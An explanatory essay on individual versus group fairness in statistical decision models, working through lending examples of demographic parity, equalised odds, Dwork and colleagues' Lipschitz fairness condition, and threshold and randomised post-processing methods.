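# Individual fairness, group fairness, and whether smoothing a model makes it treat similar people alike

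## Treating similar people alike and giving groups equal outcomes

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and who stays in jail before trial. Researchers who study the fairness of these decisions work mostly with two ideas. *Group fairness* requires that a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or an error rate, be equal across groups, for instance men and women. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment, whichever groups they belong to.

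Researchers still disagree about how far individual and group fairness conflict. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) presents them as complementary. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) agree that each covers something the other misses, but say the two are often mathematically incompatible.

A model can violate individual fairness by giving near-identical people very different scores because it has picked up chance patterns in its training data. Engineers usually address this by making the model simpler or smoother, which may also seem like a way to make it fairer.

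### From features to a decision

A lending model represents each applicant as a list of numbers, called *features*, such as income, assets and debts. Kannan (2023), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the usual way of building such a model. Developers collect past applications, each labeled yes or no, and an algorithm searches them for a rule that will also work on future applicants. His example rule multiplies the applicant's income by five, adds assets, subtracts liabilities and the size of the loan, and grants the loan if the total is above zero. The developers choose the form of the rule in advance, and training sets the weights, such as the five. Someone with an income of 20,000, assets of 10,000 and liabilities of 60,000 who asks for 40,000 gets a total of 10,000, so the rule grants the loan. With another 15,000 of debt, the total would be −5,000 and the rule would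 deny it.

The total is the *score*, and the yes or no is the *decision*. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains why the two so often come as a pair. If a lender knew the whole population, the best possible score for someone with features $x$ would be the share of people with those features who repay:

$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the person repays. The best decision rule would then be a cut-off, or threshold, on that score. The threshold sits at one half if both kinds of mistake cost the same, and higher if lending to a defaulter costs more than turning away someone who would have repaid. In practice nobody knows $r(x)$, and training produces an approximation to it.

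A model can give similar people similar scores and still lead to different decisions about them, because a threshold can split scores that are close together. With a cut-off of 0.5, applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions even though their predicted risks are almost the same.

### Equal rates across groups

The groups are usually defined by a *protected attribute*, a trait such as race or sex on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Deleting the attribute from the data mostly fails to prevent such treatment, because other features carry the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the standard example of a lender's model that has no access to race but does have the borrower's ZIP code (the American postcode), which strongly indicates race where housing is segregated. A feature like this is a *proxy*. Philosophers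 disagree about exactly what counts as a proxy (ZIP codes also track wealth, so they would predict repayment to some extent anyway), but the practical difficulty doesn't depend on the definition. It can also arise without one obvious proxy. *Classification* shows that many features that each correlate only slightly with sex, such as the individual websites in a browsing history, can together predict it quite accurately.

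Group fairness therefore looks at results and leaves the list of inputs alone. Write $\hat Y = 1$ for an approval and $A$ for the applicant's group. *Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b).$$

*Equalised odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, makes the comparison separately among people who would repay and people who would not:

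$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

With $y = 1$ the quantity is the *true positive rate*, the share of good risks whom the lender approves. With $y = 0$ it is the *false positive rate*, the share of bad risks whom the lender approves. (When a model predicts something unwelcome, such as default or a new offence, "positive" usually means the bad outcome and the names swap round, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

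Here are eight invented applicants, four from each of two groups. A higher score means a better repayment record.

| Applicant | Score | Decision | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | Approved | Yes |
| A2 | 70 | Approved | Yes |
| A3 | 50 | Refused | No |
| A4 | 40 | Refused | No |
| B1 | 80 | Refused | Yes |
| B2 | 70 | Approved | Yes |
| B3 | 50 | Approved | No |
| B4 | 40 | Refused | No |

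The lender approves two out of four applicants in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Equalised odds fails because the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in group A, while both rates are 50% in group B. A real lender would struggle to fill in the last column, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Kannan points out that the "truth" in these calculations often comes from earlier human judgements, so a model that perfectly copied a prejudiced loan officer's decisions would satisfy equalised odds with respect to that officer's labels.

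Hardt and his co-authors also objected that when groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor. But when repayment rates differ, the most accurate imperfect model will generally have different error rates in the two groups, and forcing those rates to match can make predictions worse for some people.

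### Treating like cases alike

Individual fairness is a much older idea than group fairness. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on egalitarian thought, traces the maxim that like cases should be treated alike to Plato's *Laws* and to Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*. This was the dominant view of equality until Rousseau's time, and it also held that people who are not equals have no claim to equal treatment.

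A well-known objection to the maxim of treating similar people alike is that no two people are alike in every respect, so it requires nothing until somebody specifies which respects count. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, applies this objection to automated decisions, arguing that a man and a woman with the same qualifications are "similar" only if we ignore their sex, and that consistency alone doesn't explain why we should ignore it.

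Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, specify who counts as similar with a *similarity measure* (the literature says "metric"), a rule that gives the distance between any two people for a given task. For a loan, the distance might depend on income and repayment history and ignore surname; for a hospital bed, it would depend on quite different things. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They use the measure to turn the maxim "treat similar people alike" into a Lipschitz condition, a cap on how much two people's treatment may differ given the distance between them.

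Choosing how to measure similarity can involve substantial moral judgment. In an example from Binns, a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's admissions test scores by about 100 points. It could then count a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. The college would be using individual fairness to address a concern about groups, which is a large part of why Binns thinks individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. He also warns against reading too much into the word "individual". A model that satisfies individual fairness still gives everyone with the same features the same result, so it still judges each person by a generalisation about others.

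### Why equal rates do not protect individuals

The lender in the table ranked group A by score and approved the top half, but chose applicants from group B at random. A1 and B1 have the same score and both would repay, yet only A1 gets a loan. B3 gets a loan, while A3 is refused with the same score. Checking only the approval rates would not reveal these differences, because the rates are equal for both groups.

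This can happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues observe that a lender with plenty of past data on one group and very little on the other may choose well in the first group and almost at random in the second. The poorly chosen borrowers then default more often, which can give group B a bad record that seems to justify refusing its members later. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to create that record.

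This particular lender would fail equalised odds, but that criterion too constrains only average error rates, not which people bear the errors. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses one in five of the good risks in each group, but in group A they are people who rent their homes and in group B they are people who recently changed jobs. Suppose also that its error rate among the bad risks is the same in both groups. Equalised odds then holds, yet a good risk who rents and has a steady job is refused in group A and approved in group B on the same record.

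Treating similar people alike doesn't guarantee equal group outcomes either. If fewer members of group B have high scores, a lender who treats equal scores equally will approve fewer of them. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that closing this gap after training must break individual fairness, because it requires adjusting scores differently by group, so two people who started with the same score end up with different ones. I would make a slightly weaker claim, since a lender could also give everyone the same score, which would satisfy both requirements but be useless for lending.

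### Overfitting, regularisation and smoothing

*Overfitting* means fitting accidents of the training data that do not hold for new people. Suppose the past data contain a borrower with a decent income and four years at the same address who defaulted because of a sudden illness, which the features do not record. A flexible enough model can still get this case right by giving low scores to a small pocket of people with almost exactly that income and time at the address. Kannan calls this memorising rather than learning. The next applicant in the pocket gets a low score, while someone with four months less at the same address gets a high one. A model with many such pockets is jagged, meaning that its scores jump between people whom no loan officer could tell apart. This looks like a clear violation of individual fairness, and it has nothing to do with anyone's race or sex.

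*Regularisation* is a penalty or constraint in training that favours simpler or more gradual models. Without it, the algorithm looks for the rule with the fewest or smallest errors on past cases. With it, the algorithm also counts complexity against a rule, so it leaves out an exception that would correct a single past error but keeps a pattern that runs through thousands of cases. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the main aim as preventing overfitting and producing simpler models. The same survey also uses the word for penalties on unfairness itself, such as a penalty on correlation between predictions and a protected attribute. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) clearly distinguishes the two uses. A penalty on complexity is only a way to improve predictions for new people, while a penalty on unfairness serves a separate goal and may reduce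 accuracy.

*Smoothing* is any step that makes scores change more gradually from one person to the next. Some regularisation does this during training. Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its scores. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021), for example, moves the scores of similar people closer together. A simple model is not necessarily smooth. Kannan's toy lending rule is very simple, but if the weight on income rises from five to five hundred, a trivial difference in pay will change the score greatly.

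*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) notes that individual fairness is mathematically a familiar smoothness property, meaning that a small difference between two people should produce only a small difference in how they are treated. This suggests that smoothing a model could reduce unequal treatment of similar people. But the similarity measure determines which differences count as small, and an engineer who smooths a model may be using a different measure. The smoothed model may then still treat similar people differently.

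## The 2012 proposal: similar people get similar chances

Dwork and colleagues circulated *Fairness Through Awareness* in 2011 and published it at a conference in 2012. Their running example was online advertising. A newspaper had described an ad network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments by their browsing, location and shopping, and a bank that used those segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. Such a bank could steer members of a minority towards worse cards without asking anyone's race. The proposal involves a *data owner* (here the ad network), which Dwork and colleagues assume is trustworthy, and a *vendor* (the bank), about which they assume nothing. The vendor states how much it would lose from each possible decision about each person. The data owner then looks for the rule that minimizes the vendor's expected loss while giving similar people similar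 chances.

### A cap on the difference between two people's chances

A rule in this framework gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of a refusal. A random draw then settles what happens. Write $d(x,y)$ for the distance between two people under the similarity measure, and $D$ for the distance between two distributions. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

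$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

This is the Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still call it the canonical formulation of individual fairness, though they multiply $d$ by an adjustable constant. Doubling that constant has the same effect as doubling every distance.

For $D$, the simplest choice is the *total variation distance*, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes $o$ and halves the sum:

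$$D_{tv}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{o} |P(o) - Q(o)|.$$

Suppose one visitor sees three credit cards with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another sees them with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the total variation distance is half their sum, or 0.1. When there are only two outcomes, such as approving or denying a loan, the distance is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If the similarity measure puts two applicants 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 65% and 75%. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so whoever sets the similarity measure has to scale it to match, with very similar people near 0 and very different people near 1.

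### The linear programme, solved for three applicants

Giving everybody the same chances would meet the condition but be useless for lending, so the framework also needs the vendor's costs. If $L(x,o)$ is the vendor's loss when person $x$ gets outcome $o$, and $\mu_x(o)$ is the probability of that outcome, the data owner solves

$$\min_{\mu} \; \sum_{x}\sum_{o} \mu_x(o)\,L(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{tv}(\mu_x,\mu_y) \le d(x,y) \;\text{ for all } x, y,$$

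where each $\mu_x$ must be a genuine probability distribution. This is a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, and computers solve such problems efficiently. The absolute values in $D_{tv}$ look like an obstacle, but with two outcomes each one splits into a pair of ordinary inequalities, $p_x - p_y \le d(x,y)$ and $p_y - p_x \le d(x,y)$.

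Take three invented applicants, Ida, Jon and Kay. Ida is a good risk, and refusing her would cost the lender 500 in lost profit. Approving Jon would cost an expected 300 and approving Kay an expected 400. The similarity measure puts Ida and Jon 0.1 apart, Jon and Kay 0.3 apart, and Ida and Kay 0.4 apart. Writing $p$ for each person's chance of approval, the lender wants to minimise

$$500(1-p_I) + 300\,p_J + 400\,p_K$$

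while keeping each pair's chances within their distance.

Refusing everyone costs the lender 500. Each percentage point added to Ida's chance of a loan saves 5. The first ten points don't affect Jon, because his chance may be up to ten points lower than hers. After that, each point for Ida also raises Jon's chance by a point, which costs 3 and reduces the net saving to 2. Once Ida reaches 40%, Kay's chance must rise too, and the added cost of 4 a point exceeds that saving. The best fair rule therefore gives Ida a 40% chance.

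| Rule | Ida | Jon | Kay | Expected cost | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's first choice | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | No |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 500 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 700 | Yes |
| Solution of the programme | 40% | 30% | 0% | 390 | Yes |

Even if the lender's figures of 500, 300 and 400 are exactly right, the Lipschitz condition still cuts Ida's chance from 100% to 40%. Regularisation, by contrast, aims at better predictions. The condition does rule out the abrupt jumps of an overfitted model, provided that the measure puts the people on either side of a jump close together. But it also rules out accurate sharp distinctions between those people, which leaves the lender worse off.

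The programme also needs a list of people. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs to compare, which is manageable. But if the rule has to cover everyone who might ever apply, and thirty yes-or-no features describe each person, there are more than a billion possible applicants. Dwork and colleagues assumed that the data owner has a list of the actual individuals, and left extending a rule from a sample to a whole population as a further challenge. A rule extended this way could overfit, because it can satisfy the condition on every pair in the sample and still break it for two new people.

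### Why the outcomes have to be lotteries

The lender gives Ida a 40% chance of a loan because a yes-or-no rule that met the fairness condition would cost more. A yes-or-no rule gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1, so two people's chances are either equal or differ by 1. Any two people closer than 1 must therefore get the same decision. In the example, the lender would have to refuse everyone or approve everyone, and the cheaper option costs 500, which is 110 more than the lottery.

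When people vary continuously, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition only by treating everyone the same. Suppose applicants can have any credit score from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores. If a rule approves someone at 0.9 and refuses someone at 0.4, the gap between them can be divided into 100 steps of 0.005. The decision has to flip at some step, so two applicants 0.005 apart get opposite answers, a difference 200 times larger than the condition allows. A larger Lipschitz constant doesn't help, because the gap can always be divided into smaller steps.

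*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves a version of this result for people described by any number of features, so long as every mixture of two possible people is also a possible person. The argument requires the measured distance between people to shrink as the steps between them get smaller. If the similarity measure put a large distance between two people however slightly they differed, a jump between them would be allowed. A jump would also be allowed across a real gap in the population, such as between two clusters of applicants at distance 1 with nobody in between.

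A smoother score may not produce fairer decisions, because a threshold can still split close scores, as Räz notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023). For example, a cut-off at 0.35 would approve Ida and refuse Jon. Dwork and colleagues prove that the vendor can process the outcomes further without weakening the guarantee, but their proof covers only processing after the draw. A bank can therefore undo the similar treatment if it sees the underlying chances and applies a cut-off to them, but not if it sees only which segment the network drew for a visitor.

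The way the lender makes the draw also affects how often similar people get different outcomes. With a separate draw for each applicant, Ida and Jon get different outcomes 46% of the time, though their chances differ by only ten points. Wu, Chen and Liu analyse a simple alternative in which the lender draws one random cut-off between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance reaches it. Everyone keeps the same chance, but the probability that two people get different outcomes falls to the difference between their chances, which is 10% for Ida and Jon. But the total number of approvals varies more. In this example, the lender approves both of them 30% of the time and neither 60% of the time.

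With either kind of draw, two similar people can still receive different final decisions. Course slides from the University of Waterloo describe the rule as fair only *ex ante*, meaning before the draw, and add that this is unavoidable. Someone who loses the draw to a nearly identical person can know that the two of them had nearly equal chances, but may reasonably find little comfort in that. A lottery can also give the same person different answers on different days, which many people would also call unfair.

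### The case against demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues grant that demographic parity usefully prevents an outcome from serving as a proxy for group membership. If a rule gives every outcome at equal rates to both groups, learning someone's outcome reveals nothing about which group they belong to. They reject parity as a complete definition of fairness because a rule can satisfy it and still treat people unfairly.

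Dwork and colleagues' best-known objection is that a firm could pick unqualified members of a group on purpose, to give the group a bad record. They call this senseless themselves, but they also mention a milder version in hiring, which they heard about from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. The interview numbers look fine, but the minority candidates rarely get the job.

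Selecting people at equal rates from each group can also pick the wrong people if the selector ignores group membership. Suppose that in one group's culture the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. A firm that looks for talent by recruiting finance students at equal rates from both groups will satisfy parity but hire the less talented students from the first group. A similarity measure that takes account of group membership could treat that group's engineering students as similar to finance students from the rest of the population.

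Parity for a group also does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser required to show an advertisement at equal rates to people with and without HIV could still target people with AIDS by showing it to most of them and to few of the other people with HIV.

The Lipschitz condition prevents a firm from choosing carefully in one group and deliberately badly in the other, as long as the similarity measure reflects qualifications. If a qualified member of one group is close to a qualified member of the other, their chances must also be close. The condition also prevents what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, in which a bank turns down one obviously strong majority applicant so that it can point to that person whenever a minority applicant complains.

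### When individual fairness brings equal rates with it

Treating similar people similarly will sometimes equalise group outcomes as a by-product. Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly when it must, using the *earthmover distance*. Picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible people, with more earth where the group has more members. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a share of earth costs the size of the share times the distance it travels. If $A(x)$ and $B(y)$ are the shares of each group found at $x$ and $y$, and $h(x,y)$ is the amount moved between them, then

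$$d_{EM}(A,B) = \min_{h \ge 0} \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\,d(x,y), \quad \text{with } \sum_y h(x,y) = A(x) \text{ and } \sum_x h(x,y) = B(y).$$

The theorem shows that under any rule meeting the Lipschitz condition, the two groups' average approval chances differ by at most the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals that distance.

Suppose group A has three applicants with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and group B has three with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Distance is again the difference in score. Group B's scores are group A's shifted down by 0.2, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2. This is also the largest possible gap between the groups' average chances. Each member of B can be paired with the member of A who scores 0.2 higher, and the condition keeps each pair's chances within 0.2 of each other, so the two averages are within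 0.2 as well. The gap reaches 0.2 if the lender sets each person's chance equal to their score, because group A then averages 70% and group B averages 50%.

Distances must stay below 1 because a difference in probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the earthmover distance between two groups that are far apart could otherwise be 3 or 10.

So a small earthmover distance guarantees nearly equal rates, though rates can also be equal when the distance is large. For example, giving everyone the same chance satisfies both individual fairness and parity, however different the groups are. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, therefore go too far when they conclude that the two cannot hold together for groups with very different features. They also report an experiment that fits the theorem better, in which Zhou altered a standard data set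 for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year to equalise outcomes between groups. Individual fairness fell further when the groups were further apart in earthmover distance, and it was more likely to fall when their averages differed than when only their spreads did. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, derive conditions under which the most accurate rule that satisfies parity is also individually fair.

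The theorem implies that if a lender halves the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible gap between the groups also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example. Smoothing under the right measure therefore limits group disparities, but it does so by making the lender distinguish less between any two applicants, whatever their groups.

### Fair affirmative action

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues use an example in which the measure splits people into two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high scores, and treats people within a cluster as nearly identical. In a version with 1,000 people, 100 belong to a minority. The low cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the high cluster contains the other 10 minority members and 810 majority members. A bank shows a good loan offer to the high cluster and a worse one to the low cluster.

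This rule meets the Lipschitz condition, yet 90% of the majority see the good offer and only 10% of the minority do. The bank could also abuse the rule by replacing the worse offer with a hostile message, which would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. Adding parity as a second requirement doesn't solve the problem. If everyone within a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the good offer, the two groups' averages match only when both clusters have the same chance too, so all 1,000 people face the same lottery, whatever the bank knows about them.

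Their answer, *fair affirmative action*, insists on parity and on similar treatment within each group, and gives up the strict requirement of similar treatment between members of different groups. It works in two steps:

1. Match each member of the minority to a mixture of majority members, at the least total distance, so that the matches as a whole cover the majority evenly. Similar members of the minority must get similar mixtures.
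2. Solve the original linear programme for the majority alone, with costs adjusted to include the minority members matched to them. Each member of the minority then receives the average of their matches' chances.

In the earlier example of two groups of three applicants, with B as the minority, suppose that the second step gives each member of A a chance equal to their score. Pairing each member of B with one member of A would break the rule about similar mixtures, because two different members of A are 1 apart as mixtures, while neighbouring members of B are only 0.2 apart. Each member of B therefore has to be matched with a mixture of A applicants. In one of the closest matchings that the rule allows, the member of B who scores 0.7 counts as eight parts the A applicant at 0.9, five parts the one at 0.7 and two parts the one at 0.5. This matching gives the following chances.

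| Score | Chance in group A | Chance in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no such applicant | 62% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 90% | no such applicant |

Both groups now average 70%, and within group B higher scores still bring better chances, so a firm cannot fill its quota with the weakest candidates. But in the row for 0.5, two applicants with the same score have chances of 50% and 70%, and the applicant from B with a score of 0.3 has a better chance than the applicant from A with 0.5. Dwork and colleagues prove that the total distance in the matching limits such violations on average, so the method departs more from equal treatment as the groups lie further apart.

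They offer two defences of the trade-off. Comparisons between members of different groups may rest on poorer information than comparisons within a group, which would make a strict rule about them falsely precise. And a measure based on past achievement may miss potential that someone lacked the resources to develop. In that case, one could correct the measure itself by treating the strongest members of one group as similar to those of the other, much as the college in Binns's example does with its test scores. The Lipschitz condition would then hold for every pair of people, and the question would be whether the correction is right.

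### The debt to differential privacy

The mathematics comes largely from *differential privacy*, a standard that Dwork helped define in 2006 for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. An organisation adds random noise to its answers to questions about its database. The method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number the organisation chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so nobody can infer much from the answer about whether a particular person is in the data.

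This is a Lipschitz condition in which databases take the place of people. The distance between two databases is $\varepsilon$ times the number of records by which they differ, and the distance between two distributions uses ratios:

$$D_\infty(P,Q) = \max_o \left| \ln \frac{P(o)}{Q(o)} \right|.$$

Dwork and colleagues think $D_\infty$ may also be a better choice for fairness. Because it uses a ratio, it can be large when two small probabilities differ, even if the total variation distance is close to zero. If one person has a 1% chance of an interview and another has 2%, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but $D_\infty$ is about 0.69.

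They also borrowed a privacy technique that replaces each person with a randomly drawn person nearby, with the probability falling exponentially with distance. Its error stays bounded if people differ in only a few independent ways. But they showed that for some populations whose members differ in many ways, the error of every rule that meets the ratio version of the condition grows at least in proportion to the number of ways. A lender that uses hundreds of features therefore can't count on being both precise and fair in this sense.

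Choosing a distance is harder for fairness than for privacy. In privacy, counting the records by which two databases differ is uncontroversial. De Raaij (2026) observes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that no definition of fairness has won the kind of agreement that differential privacy has. Benítez-Peña and colleagues find individual fairness less common in practice than group fairness, mainly because of the similarity measure. Critics such as Räz argue that some choices of measure make the condition nearly empty.

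Researchers still use the condition, including in settings far from credit. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies it to multiple-choice medical questions, where each "individual" is a question paired with a possible answer. Zhao and Ng object that imposing it on every pair can be too restrictive, because a few difficult comparisons may force large changes to a whole model. A common relaxation, *local individual fairness*, applies the condition only to pairs who are close. Where applicants fill the whole range of scores, the local condition implies the full one, because the limits on close pairs add up to the limit on distant ones. The local condition gives a lender more freedom only where there are gaps between applicants' scores.

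## Loan decisions adjusted to give two groups equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues designed their correction for lenders that are unable or unwilling to rebuild the model behind an existing credit score. It changes only the rule that turns scores into decisions, so that the rule meets equalised odds. To choose the new rule, the lender needs to know how scores and repayment vary within each group, but doesn't need the features that went into the score.

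### Two thresholds and a coin toss

In this invented example, a lender has data on 200 people in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay a loan.

| Score | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 700 | 45 | 8 | 50 | 5 |
| 650 to 700 | 25 | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| 600 to 650 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Below 600 | 18 | 60 | 10 | 65 |

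If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best cut-off for each group is 650. At this cut-off, the lender approves 70% of the good risks and 20% of the bad ones in group A. In group B, the lender approves 75% and 15%, because the score predicts repayment better in that group. Equalised odds fails because these rates differ between the groups.

To equalize the error rates, the lender has to lower B's true positive rate to 70% and raise its false positive rate to 20%. Moving B's cut-off can't do both, because it shifts the two rates in the same direction. The lender therefore needs a rule for B that is less accurate than any single cut-off.

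The lender solves this by using two thresholds for B. It rejects B applicants below 600, approves those above 700, and tosses a coin for everyone in between. It then approves about 70 good risks, made up of the 50 above 700 and about half of the 40 in the middle. It also approves about 20 bad risks, made up of the 5 above 700 and about half of the 30 in the middle. Both rates now match group A's, where the cut-off stays at 650.

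Each possible cut-off gives a group one pair of false positive and true positive rates, and plotting all the pairs produces the group's *ROC curve*. A lender that chooses at random between two cut-offs can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve, and this line runs along or below the curve. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the best available point lies on whichever curve is lowest at that false positive rate. The lender can use a single cut-off for the group with that curve, but needs to choose at random between cut-offs for the other groups to bring them down to the same point.

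In the example, the correction raises the number of mistakes in group B from 40 to 50 without helping group A. Hardt and colleagues defend this as an incentive for the lender to improve its score, since the lender now loses money because the score works badly for A and, unlike the applicants, it can pay for better data. They recommend the correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option. But the correction also harms applicants, since five more people in group B who would have repaid are denied loans.

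A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates, which the lender can achieve without a coin toss. If scores are evenly spread within each band of the table, the lender approves 70% of group B's good risks and 13% of its bad ones with a cut-off of 660. The lender keeps its better accuracy in group B, but an applicant with a score of 655 would now get a loan in group A and be refused in group B.

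### The cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and people grouped as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. A person counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender would make money on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, which means that lending to a defaulter cost about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who wouldn't default.

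| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, using the same cut-off for everyone made it much harder for black people to get a loan than for white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because it made the lender classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score worked worst. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to borrow.

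### The jumps at 600 and 700

In the worked example, a B applicant's chance of a loan rises from zero to 50% at a score of 600, and from 50% to certainty at 700. Two B applicants with scores of 699 and 701 are almost the same, yet the first has a 50% chance of a loan and the second is certain to get one. As with any cut-off, no Lipschitz constant is large enough to allow such a jump. The correction also treats A and B applicants with the same score differently. At 690, an A applicant is certain to get a loan, while a B applicant has a 50% chance.

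The original rule wasn't individually fair either. It had a larger jump, because everyone went from refusal to approval at 650. The correction replaces B's one large jump with two smaller ones at different scores, and it gives people with equal scores unequal chances of approval.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined these jumps on the same credit data, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In a version of the correction for black and white applicants, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

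Small and colleagues also object that some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan, which no white applicant can have at any score, while some white applicants have a 50% chance, which no black applicant can have. They propose a criterion called *equalised individual odds*, under which any chance open to someone in one group must be open to someone in every other group. This is a weak requirement, as they acknowledge, because it doesn't specify what score a person needs to get that chance.

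### Replacing the steps with a curve

Their remedy, *preferential randomisation*, keeps the lottery but lets the chance of approval rise with the score. The curve starts at zero at the lower threshold $t_0$, reaches one at the upper threshold $t_1$, and never falls or jumps in between. Its average height over the interval must equal $p$, the fixed chance in the original method. In the simplest version, two straight lines meet at the score

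$$\tau = t_0 + (1-p)(t_1 - t_0),$$

where the chance of approval is $p$. For a score $r$ between the thresholds, the chance is

$$\phi(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p\,(r-t_0)}{(1-p)(t_1-t_0)} & t_0 \le r < \tau, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{(1-p)(t_1-r)}{p\,(t_1-t_0)} & \tau \le r < t_1. \end{cases}$$

The Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steeper line. For group B in the example, $p$ is one half and the thresholds are 600 and 700, so the two lines form a single line. Each extra point adds one percentage point to the chance of a loan. The applicant with 690 now has a 90% chance instead of 50%.

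But replacing the step with the line breaks equalised odds, because the line gives a better chance of a loan to people in the upper half of the band, where more applicants would repay. If scores are spread evenly within each band, group B's true positive rate becomes 72.5% and its false positive rate 17.5%, compared with 70% and 20% in group A. Keeping the average height of the curve fixed would preserve the rates only if applicants who would repay and those who wouldn't were both spread evenly across the whole interval. The lender therefore has to find new thresholds and a new value of $p$ for the new curve, and the published results use different values for each type of curve.

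Small and colleagues tested straight lines and three kinds of smoother curve. Each slope in this table is the largest percentage-point change in the chance of a loan for one extra point of credit score.

| Rule | Accuracy, white | Steepest slope, white | Accuracy, black | Steepest slope, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance between thresholds | 82.424% | infinite | 81.483% | infinite |
| Straight lines | 82.435% | 4.4 | 81.480% | 22.2 |
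| Quadratic | 82.440% | 4.6 | 81.486% | 41.6 |
| Cubic | 82.430% | 9.1 | 81.487% | 33.8 |
| Fourth-order | 82.432% | 2.7 | 81.482% | 9.2 |

Compared with the coin-toss method, the curves lost almost no accuracy, and some gained a little. They also kept the gap in error rates between groups below 0.0002, whereas choosing the most accurate cut-off for each group left a gap of 0.28. But the coin-toss method already gives up accuracy to achieve equalised odds, so the results don't show that equalised odds itself requires a smaller loss of accuracy.

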